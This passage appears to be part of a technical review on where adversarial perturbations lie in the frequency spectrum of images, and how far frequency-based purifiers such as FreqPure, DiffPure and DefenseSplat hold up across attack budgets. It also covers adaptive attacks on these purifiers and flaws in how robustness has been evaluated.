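The model picture from the previous section has 32 × 32 pixels, a standard deviation of 0.25 and power that falls as 1/f², which gives it a typical amplitude of 1.76/f. A perturbation that moves every pixel up or down by 8/255, in a pattern with a flat spectrum, has an amplitude of about 0.031 in each coefficient. This is 1.8% of the picture's amplitude at f = 1 and 29% at f = 16.

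The relative damage rises sixteenfold even though every coefficient received the same energy, so a rising curve of relative damage does not show that an attack concentrates on high frequencies. The curve rises even for a perturbation that has more energy at low frequencies, as long as its spectrum falls less steeply than the picture's. The table compares three perturbations with the same total energy.

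| Perturbation's power | Relative size at f = 1 | Relative size at f = 16 | Share of its energy below f = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 1.8% | 29% | 19% |
| Falls as 1/f | 5.5% | 22% | 42% |
| Falls as 1/f², like the picture | 12.5% | 12.5% | 75% |

In the 1/f case, a coefficient at f = 1 gets 16 times as much energy as one at f = 16, but the relative damage is still four times as large at f = 16.

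Adding up energy can also mislead. The flat perturbation has 81% of its energy at f = 8 or above because most of the 1,024 coefficients are there. The number of coefficients at a given distance from the zero frequency grows roughly in proportion to that distance. Yin and colleagues, for example, score image corruptions by the share of energy in a 27 × 27 square around the highest frequency, a measure on which plain random noise would score 71%.

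Pei and colleagues' phase curve has the same property, even though they report phase damage in angles rather than as a percentage. If a coefficient is an arrow of length |X| and the perturbation moves its tip by |D|, the arrow turns by at most arcsin(|D| / |X|). For the flat perturbation, that limit is 1 degree at f = 1 and about 17 degrees at f = 16. A flat perturbation would therefore make both of their curves rise with frequency.

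Yin and colleagues averaged the spectra of successful PGD perturbations on CIFAR-10 and found that perturbations against an ordinarily trained network were uniformly distributed across frequencies. They still call these perturbations high-frequency, but only relative to natural images. When the network was adversarially trained, the perturbations had a spectrum similar to that of natural images.

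Other papers are less careful about the distinction. Huang and colleagues, who designed MANI-Pure, support their claim that perturbations concentrate at high frequencies partly with a plot in which the spectra of clean and attacked pictures agree at low and middle frequencies and separate at high ones. *FMVP* (2026), which describes a purifier for video, compares power spectra with clean baselines and reports a "high-frequency energy surge" from PGD. A flat perturbation would look much the same. In the model picture, it raises the power by 0.03% at f = 1 and by 8% at f = 16. If the picture's power fell as steeply as it does on CIFAR-10, the increase at f = 16 would be nearly 30%. This comparison therefore can't establish that the perturbations in these papers favour high frequencies, though they may well do so.

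The cosine similarities that Zhang and colleagues computed for each wavelet band are also a relative measure. If the perturbation is uncorrelated with the picture, a similarity of c means that the perturbation's energy in that band is 1/c² − 1 times the picture's. Under that assumption, their average similarities imply that the perturbation has about 0.08% of the picture's energy in the coarsest band and 139% in the finest. Most of that difference could come from the picture's spectrum rather than the perturbation's.

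The relative size of a perturbation shows which parts of the input are still close to the original. An amplitude that is off by 2% is a good estimate of the clean one, regardless of the attacker's goal, and FreqPure needs such estimates to guide purification. Whether a 2% change is harmless depends on its effect on the classifier, which relative size doesn't measure.

### From energy to effect

For a small perturbation, the change in the classifier's loss is approximately

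L(x + δ) − L(x) ≈ Σ Re(G*(u, v) · D(u, v)),

where G is the transform of the loss gradient, the star denotes the complex conjugate and Re takes the real part. The picture's amplitude |X| does not appear. A change of 0.031 at f = 1 matters as much as a change of 0.031 at f = 16 if the gradient is equally strong and equally well aligned at both, even though one is 2% of the picture's amplitude and the other 29%. (The gradient itself depends on the picture, so |X| can matter indirectly.)

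When an attack takes a single step under an ℓ2 limit, the perturbation is a rescaled copy of the gradient. As long as the first-order approximation holds, each frequency contributes to the rise in loss in proportion to its energy, |D|², so the perturbation's spectrum shows which frequencies raise the loss most.

The sign operation in ℓ∞ attacks breaks this link. Suppose the gradient along a row of 32 pixels is a smooth wave with 2 cycles. Taking its sign produces a square wave with 82% of its power at 2 cycles, 10% at 6, 5% at 10 and 3% at 14. The gradient is zero at the three higher frequencies, so the perturbation's energy there adds nothing to the loss in the formula above. That energy appears because the attack uses the whole budget ε at every pixel. Doing so helps the attacker because a square wave of height ε has a 2-cycle component 27% stronger than a smooth wave of the same height.

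Maiya and colleagues mention only leakage from low frequencies into high ones, but on a pixel grid high frequencies also leak into low ones. Taking the sign of a wave with 10 cycles across 32 pixels produces a component at 30 cycles, with about a third of the amplitude of the main one. On that grid, 30 cycles is indistinguishable from 2, so the component appears at a low frequency.

Real gradients mix many waves. If their values follow a Gaussian distribution with mean zero, and ρ is the correlation between the gradient at two pixels, then the correlation between the two signs is

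(2/π) arcsin ρ = (2/π)(ρ + ρ³/6 + 3ρ⁵/40 + …).

The first term has exactly the gradient's spectrum and accounts for 2/π, or 64%, of the energy. The other terms spread the remaining 36% more broadly. The exact figures will differ for PGD, which repeats the step and clips the result, but an ℓ∞ perturbation should generally have a flatter spectrum than the gradient. Anyone who infers the classifier's weaknesses from the perturbation's spectrum will therefore think they are more evenly spread across frequencies than they are.

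A perturbation's energy at each frequency still roughly indicates which frequencies the classifier responds to. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) found that the power spectra of perturbations closely resemble the target model's sensitivity to each frequency. This sensitivity varied with dataset, training method and architecture, and the match persisted when training deliberately changed it. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) reports that PGD perturbations against a simple classifier built on a diffusion model's internal features had less high-frequency content than those against an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, and resembled those against an adversarially trained one.

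But these measurements don't settle the question of datasets. In the 2023 study, ordinarily trained ImageNet models were most sensitive at middle and high frequencies, whereas Maiya and colleagues found the largest gradients for such models at low and middle frequencies. The disagreement may be smaller than it seems, because the two studies use different transforms and Maiya and colleagues' maps show only rankings.

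### Filtering the picture also filters the label

As Maiya and colleagues objected, deleting the low frequencies from an attacked image also deletes much of what identifies the object, so the classifier's accuracy on the filtered image is poor evidence of where the perturbation lies.

The size of this problem depends on the dataset. Maiya and colleagues trained networks on images with 90% of the lowest quarter of the frequencies deleted. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on TinyImageNet and 35% on ImageNet.

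The occlusion score, which *Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN* (2020) introduced, has the same limitation because it measures how much the classifier relies on a frequency, not how much of an attack is there. In their own version, Wani and colleagues deleted more and more of the low or high frequencies until the model's answer changed. They describe this as a "reliance test", which is a better name for it.

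Removing high frequencies is also an unreliable test of where a perturbation lies, because the filter itself can lower accuracy. In *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested an ordinary ResNet-18 on unattacked CIFAR-10 pictures. Accuracy was 94.43% without a filter, 46.71% when they kept only the central 16 × 16 square of the Fourier plane, and 17.93% with an 8 × 8 square. A filter could therefore remove the whole attack and still leave this network wrong about most pictures.

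Chen and colleagues improved the measurement by comparing clean and attacked pictures under the same filter, but the drop in accuracy can't exceed the accuracy on the filtered clean pictures. On TinyImageNet, where pictures are 64 pixels wide, Huang and Lin's network scored 2.98% on clean pictures with a 16 × 16 square and 18.42% with a 32 × 32 square. With the 16 × 16 square, the low-frequency part of an attack can therefore lower accuracy by at most 2.98 percentage points.

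This may partly explain why Chen and colleagues found that the low-frequency part of an attack barely harms convolutional networks on TinyImageNet. Their CIFAR-10 result is more reliable, because the difference stayed small there even when accuracy on filtered pictures reached tens of percent.

### Removing bands from the perturbation itself

An experimenter, unlike a defender, has both the clean image and the attacked one. Subtracting the clean image from the attacked one gives the perturbation. The experimenter can then filter only the perturbation and add the result back to the clean image. The clean image keeps all its label information, so any remaining errors come from what is left of the perturbation.

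*On the Limitations of Denoising Strategies as Adversarial Defenses* (2020) measured where perturbations lie by removing parts of them and testing the classifier's accuracy. The experiment used 10,000 ImageNet images, a ResNet-152 classifier with about 79% clean accuracy, and PGD perturbations under four ℓ∞ limits. A wavelet transform split each perturbation into the subbands LL (coarse content) and LH, HL and HH (detail). The table gives the accuracy after each removal.

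| Removed from the perturbation | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LL | 18% | 6% | 3% | 2% |
| LH | 2% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| HL | 2% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| HH | 1% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| LL, LH and HL | 72% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Removing LL, the low-frequency subband, helped most, which counts against the view that attacks work mainly through fine detail. Removing all three detail subbands together still left a strong attack. Only the finest diagonal detail, HH, was nearly harmless by itself. The paper concludes that a defence should treat several frequency bands at once.

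The test supports that conclusion for the bands it used, but those bands are wide. In an image 224 pixels across, LL covers frequencies up to about 56 cycles per side, so it includes outlines and much of the texture. FreqPure preserves a much narrower range, so all of an attack's damage to LL could lie between 10 and 56 cycles without contradicting FreqPure's assumption.

Perturbations are also redundant, which makes the single-band rows hard to interpret. The same study removed parts of perturbations at random image positions. With the fast gradient sign method at 8/255, removing half of the perturbation barely changed accuracy, and removing 80% raised it only from 11% to 17%. A PGD perturbation may be less redundant, but near-zero accuracy after removing one subband is still weak evidence that the subband was unimportant.

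In a related test of the study's own purifier, its designers switched off compression for some subbands at a time. Leaving LL uncompressed lowered robust accuracy by 10.6 to 19.1 percentage points, depending on the budget, and leaving all three detail subbands uncompressed lowered it by 10.7 to 23.5. Compressing both parts mattered, but these are bands of learned features, which need not match the same bands of the picture.

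Huang and Lin's group ran a finer version of the direct test in 2023. They made perturbations with 20 steps of PGD at 8/255, kept only a k × k square of coefficients around either the lowest or the highest frequency, and added the result to clean pictures. Both squares contain the same number of coefficients, so the comparison does not favour high frequencies just because there are more of them.

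With ordinary ResNet-18 models, either part of the perturbation alone brought accuracy close to zero once the square was large enough. At equal sizes, the high-frequency part reduced accuracy more on CIFAR-10, and the low-frequency part reduced it more on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. For adversarially trained models on the two CIFAR datasets, low frequencies caused most of the drop in accuracy.

The result reversed between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which makes this comparison the most informative. Both datasets consist of 32 × 32 photographs, and the architecture, attack and budget were the same, so neither image size nor budget can explain the reversal. This strengthens Maiya and colleagues' claim that the dataset matters, and suggests that the classes a network has to tell apart may matter as much as the general look of the pictures.

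Huang and colleagues also trained networks only on images without high frequencies. PGD perturbations against these networks shifted towards low frequencies, and accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 was 0.05%. Making a classifier ignore fine detail therefore changed the perturbation's frequencies but gave almost no protection.

The other way to measure effect is to restrict the attack to chosen frequencies while computing it, as DCT-PGD does. This needs a control, because the restriction also shrinks the attack's search space, which alone could change its success. In *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019) varied which frequencies they kept and tested the attacks on leading defences from a 2017 competition. Restriction improved the attacks only when it kept the low frequencies, so the smaller search space did not explain the improvement.

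### What a fair measurement would report

A fair measurement would define each frequency band in cycles per image and state how many coefficients it contains, because "low frequency" can mean either FreqPure's two dozen coefficients or the quarter of the spectrum in the LL wavelet subband. For each band, it would report the average energy per coefficient of both the perturbation and the image, so readers can compare them. It would cover ℓ2 as well as ℓ∞ attacks, to show how much of the perturbation's spectrum comes from the sign operation used in ℓ∞ attacks.

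A study measuring the effect of a frequency band would filter the perturbation and leave the image unchanged. It would report the classifier's accuracy both when only that band of the perturbation is kept and when only that band is removed, because the two results can disagree. For example, if either of two bands is enough to fool the classifier, each looks decisive when kept alone and irrelevant when removed. The study would also remove the same amount of the perturbation's energy at random, to show how much accuracy improves just because the perturbation is smaller.

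Shapley values can divide the lost accuracy among the bands. A band's Shapley value is the change in accuracy it causes when the experimenter adds the bands one at a time, averaged over every possible order. In the example of two sufficient bands, each gets half the lost accuracy. *Interpreting Global Perturbation Robustness of Image Models using Axiomatic Spectral Importance Decomposition* (2024) uses this method to divide a model's predictive power among the frequency bands of its input, and the same calculation would work for the bands of a perturbation. It requires 16 combinations for the four wavelet subbands and 256 for eight bands.

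Accuracy is also a poor measure when an attack nearly always succeeds, as in Wani and colleagues' test. Smaller attack budgets help, as does recording the margin, which is the gap in log-probability between the model's answer and the next most likely one. Wani and colleagues found that deleting frequencies from a picture reduced the margin well before the answer changed.

Most importantly for a purifier, the measured perturbation should come from an attack on the purifier and classifier together. The spectra in Pei and colleagues' and Yin and colleagues' papers come from attacks on a classifier alone. Yin and colleagues warn that such statistics depend on how the attacker constructs the perturbation, and an attacker who knows that a purifier will regenerate the fine detail has good reason to construct it differently.

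## What changes as the perturbation budget grows

A purifier that keeps a fixed band of low frequencies relies on the perturbation being weak there, and how weak it is depends on the budget. In the 32 × 32 model picture, whose power falls as 1/f², the typical amplitude is 1.76/f, while a flat perturbation that uses the whole budget has amplitude ε throughout. The perturbation therefore exceeds a tenth of the picture's amplitude above

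f = 0.176/ε.

Doubling the budget halves this frequency. The last column of the table compares the perturbation with the noise that DiffPure adds at its usual CIFAR-10 setting, t* = 0.1.

| Budget | Perturbation exceeds a tenth of the picture above | Relative size at f = 1 | DiffPure's noise ÷ perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | f = 11.2 | 0.9% | 10.8 |
| 8/255 | f = 5.6 | 1.8% | 5.4 |
| 16/255 | f = 2.8 | 3.6% | 2.7 |
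| 32/255 | f = 1.4 | 7.1% | 1.4 |
| 64/255 | every frequency | 14% | 0.7 |

The one-tenth line is arbitrary, because relative size alone doesn't show whether a change fools the classifier, but any other line would move at the same rate. With the steeper spectrum that Mao and Li measured on CIFAR-10, the one-tenth line moves a little more slowly, from 7.7 at 4/255 to 4.6 at 8/255 and 2.8 at 16/255.

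A fixed cut-off therefore suits only one budget. If a defender sets it for 4/255 and the attacker uses 16/255, the purifier keeps some waves that the perturbation has changed by 40%. If the defender sets it for 16/255 and the attacker uses 4/255, the purifier keeps about 20 of the 1,024 coefficients and discards several hundred that were nearly clean. Setting the cut-off too low is safer than setting it too high, but the image loses more detail.

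Pei and colleagues chose FreqPure's cut-offs by running PGD at 8/255. The finest wave whose amplitude FreqPure copies has a frequency of about 2.8, so a flat perturbation changes that amplitude by 5% at that budget, 10% at 16/255 and 20% at 32/255. The method therefore has some margin, but a limited one. Its phase tolerance of 0.2 would hold at larger budgets. If the tolerance is in radians, a flat perturbation typically needs a budget of about 64/255 to shift the preserved phases that far.

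Purifiers without an explicit cut-off have a similar problem. If the perturbation budget grew from 8/255 to 16/255, DiffPure would have to double its noise to keep the same ratio of noise to perturbation. That would halve the frequency below which most of the image survives, from about 10 to about 5.

### DefenseSplat: one filter at three budgets

*DefenseSplat* (Qiao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested a fixed high-frequency filter at several budgets, but to protect 3D Gaussian splatting rather than a classifier. Splatting builds a 3D scene from photographs taken at known camera positions. It represents the scene as a cloud of coloured, partly transparent ellipsoids called Gaussians. It adjusts these until the scene rendered from each camera position matches the photograph, and adds more where they are needed to match the photographs.

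The attack, Poison-Splat, exploits that last step. The attacker trains a substitute splatting model and perturbs the photographs to raise the total variation of the rendered images (roughly the sum of the brightness differences between neighbouring pixels). The victim's system then adds Gaussians to reproduce the false texture, so training takes longer and uses more memory. A server may run out of memory.

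This objective inherently favours high frequencies. A wave of amplitude a that repeats f times along a row adds about 4af to the total variation, so a fine wave increases it more than a coarse wave of the same amplitude. A classifier's loss has no such built-in preference, so the results may not apply to classifiers.

Qiao and colleagues measured agreement between photographs to find which frequency bands the attack damages. They split each photograph into wavelet subbands and rescaled each subband to the full brightness range. One program picked out distinctive points in each subband, and another looked for the same points in photographs taken from other positions. Their measure, the matching rate, is the number of matched points divided by the number of points found, averaged over pairs of photographs. The low band is LL, and the high band is the average of LH and HL. They left out HH,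 which holds less than 0.08% of the energy in almost all the datasets.

The defence sets LH, HL and HH to zero, keeps LL unchanged and transforms back. Splatting then tends to average out remaining texture that differs between views. An extra penalty discourages the long, thin Gaussians that splatting uses to fit false texture that is consistent across views.

At a budget of 16/255, the defence worked well. On the nine scenes of the Mip-NeRF 360 dataset, training on attacked photographs took 61 minutes and produced 5.91 million Gaussians. Adding the filter and the penalty reduced these to 34 minutes and 2.16 million Gaussians, fewer than the 2.62 million from clean photographs. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which measures closeness to the true view in decibels, rose from 25.18 to 27.47, compared with 29.06 for clean photographs. When the photographs were clean, the defence lowered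 the PSNR by 0.3 decibels on this dataset and by almost 3 on another, LLFF.

Qiao and colleagues also tested an "Adaptive Attack", which adds a term that keeps the attacked photographs statistically close to the clean ones. That term does not depend on the filter, so the attack is not adaptive in the sense used for classifier defences.

#### The shift towards low frequencies

The budget experiment measured matching rates on two scenes, Train and Truck. The percentages in brackets are decreases relative to the clean rate.

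| Budget | Matching rate, low band | Matching rate, high band |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 54.44 | 47.36 |
| 16/255 | 53.15 (2.37%) | 40.81 (13.83%) |
| 32/255 | 51.23 (5.90%) | 37.35 (21.14%) |
| 64/255 | 43.93 (19.31%) | 35.23 (25.61%) |

As the perturbation budget grew from 16/255 to 64/255, the fall in the high band slightly less than doubled, while the fall in the low band grew eightfold. Qiao and colleagues conclude that the attack's target gradually shifts from high to low frequencies, and they predict that at still larger budgets the low band may be damaged more than the high one. They nevertheless give two reasons for filtering only the high frequencies.

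Their first reason is that attackers usually want a perturbation that people can't see, so very strong attacks matter little in practice. This is reasonable where a person checks the pictures, and Sharma and colleagues found low-frequency perturbations perceptible at 16/255. But a server that builds scenes from uploaded photographs may process them without anyone looking, and an attacker who only wants to exhaust its memory has little need to hide the perturbation.

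The second reason is that strong attacks still use high frequencies, so the filter removes part of the perturbation. The paper's comparison of defences tests this, and includes Difix, which cleans up images with a single-step diffusion model and can alter any frequency. Each cell gives PSNR, then structural similarity (SSIM), and higher is better for both.

| Budget | No defence | DefenseSplat with penalty | Difix |
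|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | 24.03 / 0.662 | 25.03 / 0.824 | 23.59 / 0.787 |
| 32/255 | 20.36 / 0.449 | 23.61 / 0.703 | 22.22 / 0.707 |
| 64/255 | 15.55 / 0.272 | 19.38 / 0.454 | 19.18 / 0.504 |

The 16/255 row equals the average of the separate Train and Truck results, so this comparison seems to use the same two scenes.

The second reason holds up, in a limited sense. The filter does better than no defence at every budget, and it cuts the number of Gaussians by more than half, which is what a server's operator cares about most. But it removes the same share of the perturbation however large it is. If the perturbation's energy is spread evenly across the four subbands, zeroing three of them removes three quarters of that energy and so halves the perturbation's ℓ2 norm. The defended system should then do about as well at a given budget as the undefended system does at half that budget. The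 table fits this closely. DefenseSplat scores 19.38 and 0.454 at 64/255, and the undefended system scores 20.36 and 0.449 at 32/255.

DefenseSplat's PSNR lead over Difix also shrinks, from 1.44 decibels at 16/255 to 0.20 at 64/255. Difix matches DefenseSplat in SSIM at 32/255 and is clearly ahead at 64/255. At both of those budgets, it also does better on LPIPS, a measure of perceived difference. These changes would be expected if damage to the low band, which the filter leaves alone, becomes more important. They could also reflect a pretrained diffusion model's general ability to produce natural-looking images, because Difix already had a slightly better LPIPS score at 16/255 when Qiao and colleagues averaged over all eight scenes of that dataset.

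### Classifier purifiers at several budgets

Few researchers have tested classifier purifiers over a range of perturbation budgets. Pei and colleagues evaluated FreqPure at one budget for each dataset and norm, and Huang and colleagues did the same for MANI-Pure. Wesego and Rooshenas used only the usual budgets on CIFAR-10, as did *Divide and Conquer* (2025), which describes another diffusion purifier. Amerehi and Healy varied the strength of the purifier but not the attack.

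The amount of computation an attack requires is part of the explanation. *Keep It Real* (2025), which is mainly about purifiers based on image compression, reports that one successful attack on a diffusion purifier took two days on two A100 GPUs.

That paper and *LoRID* (Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues, 2024) do give accuracies at more than one budget. LoRID is a CIFAR-10 purifier that replaces one long round of adding and removing noise with many short ones. An optional first step, Tucker decomposition, compresses the image to a simpler approximation. The purifier in *Keep It Real* is apparently Lee and Kim's, on ImageNet. All figures are accuracies in percent.

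| Purifier and attack | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRID, AutoAttack on the classifier alone | – | 88.39 | 85.86 | 69.87 | – |
| LoRID with Tucker step, same attack | – | 88.12 | 86.23 | 78.04 | – |
| Lee and Kim's purifier, PGD with EOT | 42.15 | 28.1 | – | – | – |
| Same purifier, gradients from a U-Net | – | 69.0 | – | – | 12.0 |
| Same purifier, random noise | – | – | – | – | 27.0 |

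LoRID seems to tolerate large budgets well, but its settings were retuned for each one. Without the Tucker step, it used 5 rounds at 8/255, 8 at 16/255 and 12 at 32/255. A real defender doesn't know the attacker's budget and has to pick one setting. Clean accuracy stayed close to 89% at the stronger settings, so always using the strongest might do little harm here.

The attacker in these tests also knew nothing about the purifier. When Zollicoffer and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge at 8/255, accuracy was 59.14%, which is 29 points below the figure in the table. That loss is larger than the loss from quadrupling the budget. They report no such test at 16/255 or 32/255.

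The Tucker step shows how the best defence can change with the budget. Compression introduces an error E of its own, and in their analysis it pays off only if

E + ‖what compression leaves of δ‖ < ‖δ‖.

E comes from the image and doesn't grow with the perturbation budget, but the right-hand side does. The step therefore made almost no difference at a budget of 8/255 and added 8 points at 32/255.

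In *Keep It Real*, accuracy under PGD falls steeply between 4/255 and 8/255. The 28.1% is an average over iterations 50 to 100, and the lowest value was 21.9%. The attack with gradients from a U-Net, an image-to-image network, did not reduce accuracy at 8/255, where it was a percentage point higher than on clean images. The attack succeeded at 64/255, but random noise of that size alone cut accuracy from 61.3% to 27.0%, so tests at such budgets partly measure how well the classifier handles badly degraded images.

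*Purify++* (2023) tested four budgets from 2/255 to 16/255 on CIFAR-10, again with PGD against the classifier alone. None of these tests used a purifier that deliberately keeps low frequencies, so it is unknown whether FreqPure's advantage holds at 16/255.

Reporting a single budget is an old habit in the field. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) counted 22 robustness papers at three recent conferences and found that 12 gave results for only one. The alternative is a curve,

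ρ(ε) = the share of pictures whose smallest successful perturbation is larger than ε.

*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) estimated such curves with attacks that search for the smallest perturbation that fools the model. The curves of different defences often cross. Moving away from the standard budget shifted 17 CIFAR-10 defences by at least five places in the ranking under ℓ2, and all ten ImageNet models by at least two places under ℓ∞.

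With a randomised purifier, a perturbation that works on one run may fail on the next, so an evaluator would have to define success as, for example, a wrong answer in half of all runs. Plotting attack success against budget separately for perturbations confined to each frequency band would then show how large the budget must be before an attacker can exploit a band that the purifier preserves.

### A larger perturbation or a different one

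The shift that Qiao and colleagues observed could occur either because the attack produces the same pattern at every budget and only makes it stronger, or because a larger budget allows a different pattern.

The first explanation could account for Qiao and colleagues' numbers by itself. Multiplying a perturbation by four multiplies its energy by 16 in every band, so the share in each band stays the same. But the image is weakest at high frequencies, so matching fails there first and has less room to fall further as the budget grows. Suppose the image is three times as strong in the low band as in the high one, coefficient for coefficient. A flat perturbation at 64/255 would then be a third larger, relative to the low band, than one at 16/255 is relative to the high band. The measured falls, 19.31% and 13.83%, are consistent with that. Qiao and colleagues don't compare the spectra of the perturbations,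 so the claim that "the target shifts" goes further than their evidence.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect the same pattern at small budgets. To second order, a perturbation δ raises the loss by g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ, where g is the gradient and H is the matrix of second derivatives. Under an ℓ2 limit, the best perturbation is

δ = (λI − H)⁻¹ g,

where λ is a number that falls as the budget grows. At tiny budgets λ is much larger than anything in H, so δ is just a rescaled gradient. As λ falls, the directions in which the loss curves upward most steeply take a growing share. A larger budget would therefore move the attack towards low frequencies only if the loss curved most steeply along smooth patterns. That could differ from one classifier to another, and none of the budget experiments above measured it.

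*Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN* offers another mechanism. It argues that low-frequency changes distort pixels more than high-frequency changes of equal spectral energy, so a tight limit pushes attackers towards high frequencies. A looser limit would then let them return to low frequencies. This can't be right for ℓ2 distance, because the Fourier and cosine transforms preserve length, so changes of equal spectral energy cause equal distortion. The argument relies on a lower bound for the distortion, and a higher lower bound doesn't imply a higher distortion.

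There is little direct evidence that perturbations shift to lower frequencies as the budget grows. *Adversarial Attacks with Time-Scale Representations* (2021) compared wavelet-based perturbations at budgets of 0.05 and 0.1 of the brightness range, or about 13/255 and 26/255. In one picture, the number of texture-like patches rose from 6 to about 28, but the paper calls for more investigation, and extra patches don't clearly show a move to lower frequencies. Huang and colleagues concluded in a 2023 study of spectra that attacks adapt to whichever band a model is sensitive to, but they used a budget of 8/255 throughout. Low-frequency attacks also don't always need a large budget. At 8/255, they succeeded about as often as high-frequency ones against the vision-language model that Wani and colleagues tested.

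A simple experiment would separate the two explanations by multiplying the perturbation found at 16/255 by four and comparing it with the one the same attack finds at 64/255. The comparison would cover the share of energy in each frequency band and the damage each perturbation does. If the two agree, a defender can calculate in advance how far to lower the cut-off for the largest budget worth defending against. If the perturbation found at 64/255 has more of its energy at low frequencies and does more damage, the attack is adapting to the larger budget, and a cut-off calculated from weaker attacks will be too high.

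## Whether attackers can move into the frequencies a defence keeps

Most of the spectra described so far come from attacks that didn't take the purifier into account. But designers publish their methods, so a realistic attacker knows which frequencies a purifier keeps and can put the perturbation there.

### The competition defences of 2017

The oldest clear test, now mainly of historical interest, dates from 2019, when Sharma and colleagues attacked the four best defences from a 2017 competition run by the NeurIPS machine-learning conference. Each defence put a preprocessor in front of a group of ImageNet classifiers. The winner used a trained denoiser. Of the other three, one resized and padded the picture at random, another applied shifts, zooms and rotations, and the third replaced each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood.

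Sharma and colleagues placed each preprocessor in front of the same adversarially trained network. They computed the perturbations on that network alone, so the attack did not adapt to the preprocessors. A mask restricted each perturbation to the lowest, middle or highest DCT frequencies, or to a random set of them. For images 299 pixels wide, a typical mask kept 128 × 128 coefficients, about 18% of the total.

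Averaged over the four defences, low-frequency perturbations succeeded far more often than unrestricted ones, while those restricted to other frequencies generally did worse. Low-frequency perturbations fooled the network as often with the winning denoiser as without it. The defences had apparently worked only because ordinary perturbations contain so much fine detail.

"Low frequency" was a broad category here. DCT coefficient k completes k/2 cycles along a side, so the 128 × 128 mask reached about 64 cycles and included outlines and much of the texture. Restricting attacks to these frequencies helped only where adversarial training had already made other perturbations less effective. Unrestricted attacks remained stronger against an ordinary network. Sharma and colleagues leave open whether robustness at low frequencies is inherently hard to achieve or whether adversarial training just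 rarely produces low-frequency perturbations.

The result has two other limits. At the competition's budget of 16/255, people could see the low-frequency perturbations, although they could still recognise the objects. The effect also did not carry over to CIFAR-10, where Sharma and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained network at 8/255 and found that each tighter restriction made the attack weaker.

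| DCT coefficients the attacker could change, per channel | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| All 32 × 32 | 54.6% |
| Lowest 24 × 24 | 48.1% |
| Lowest 16 × 16 | 46.4% |
| Lowest 8 × 8 | 37.0% |
| Lowest 4 × 4 | 26.5% |

The last row still matters for FreqPure, because a 4 × 4 mask reaches only 1.5 cycles along each side, roughly the region FreqPure preserves on CIFAR-10. The network mislabelled 12.9% of unaltered pictures, so an attacker restricted almost entirely to this region about doubled its errors. This assumes that the success rate includes pictures the network already got wrong, as the rates of about 14% for the weakest attacks suggest. Adversarially trained networks are unusually sensitive at these frequencies, and an ordinary network would probably lose less accuracy.

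### Steering the diffusion model

Kassis and colleagues take the most sceptical view of diffusion purification. In *DiffBreak* (NeurIPS 2025, revised February 2026), they argue that an attacker doesn't need to get a perturbation past the purifier, because the purifier is a neural network that the attacker can manipulate.

The usual argument for diffusion purification assumes a perfect score. The probability that an input x′ becomes the purified picture x̂ is then proportional to

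p(x̂) · exp(−α(t*)‖x̂ − x′‖² / (2(1 − α(t*)))),

where p(x̂) is the probability of x̂ among natural pictures. The first factor favours pictures that look natural, and the second favours pictures close to the input. An output that still carries an adversarial pattern should be very unlikely.

A real score network only approximates the score, and its errors depend on its input. Kassis and colleagues prove that an attack that follows the classifier's gradient back through the purifier in effect maximises the probability of a wrong label, averaged over the purifier's random paths. The attack does this by choosing inputs that change how the score network behaves along those paths, without changing the network's weights.

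The theorem identifies what the attack increases but doesn't bound how much a perturbation of a given size can increase it, so the practical case rests on experiments. Still, the argument undermines the common assumption that regenerating a frequency band isolates it from the attacker. A score network is nonlinear, so a change to the broad shapes of the input can affect the fine detail that the network generates.

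### How earlier tests overstated robustness

Kassis and colleagues attribute defences' good results in earlier evaluations partly to faulty gradients. Some attackers averaged too few random runs, which left the gradient noisy. Some software also rounded time values differently in the forward and backward calculations, so the two evaluated the score network at slightly different times.

In purifiers that use the input as a guide, the input affects the result at every reverse step, and a correct attack has to follow all of those paths. When the guidance is a gradient, the attack also needs second derivatives. MimicDiffusion, which generates the purified picture from pure noise and uses the input only as a guide, reported 92.67% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Under an attack that restored the missing gradients, all 128 purifications gave the right label for only 2.73% of pictures, and a majority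 did for 25.78%. FreqPure also brings the attacked input back at every reverse step, so an attack on it has to include those paths too.

The other fault was in how researchers counted successes. Most of them purified the final attacked picture once and recorded whether the label was right, but a random defence can give a different result each time. If a picture fails in 10% of independent purifications, it will usually pass a single test, but an attacker who can submit it ten times has a 65% chance of at least one success.

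The table shows how much the gradients and the counting rule affect the robust accuracy, in percent, of two purifiers on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. GDMP is the early method that uses the whole attacked picture as its guide.

| Counting rule | DiffPure, earlier result | DiffPure, corrected | GDMP, earlier result | GDMP, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One purification | 62.11 | 48.05 | 24.53 | 19.53 |
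| All of 20 purifications must be right | 56.25 | 30.86 | 40.97 | 10.55 |
| All of 10 must be right, checked at each attack step | 36.91 | 17.19 | 31.05 | 7.03 |
| Majority of 10 | – | 39.45 | – | 16.80 |

The rows aren't strictly comparable because they use different classifiers and numbers of attack steps. In the third row, the attack changed too, from PGD in the earlier results to AutoAttack in the corrected ones, so better gradients may not explain the whole difference.

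The strictest rules are also hard on any randomised defence, because they count a picture as lost after a single failure. That suits a spam filter that lets senders try repeatedly, but not a system that can purify each picture several times and take a vote. If purification fails 10% of the time on a picture, a majority vote over ten purifications would almost never get it wrong. Majority voting is therefore a fairer test of what a careful defender could achieve, and DiffPure kept 39.45% accuracy under it.

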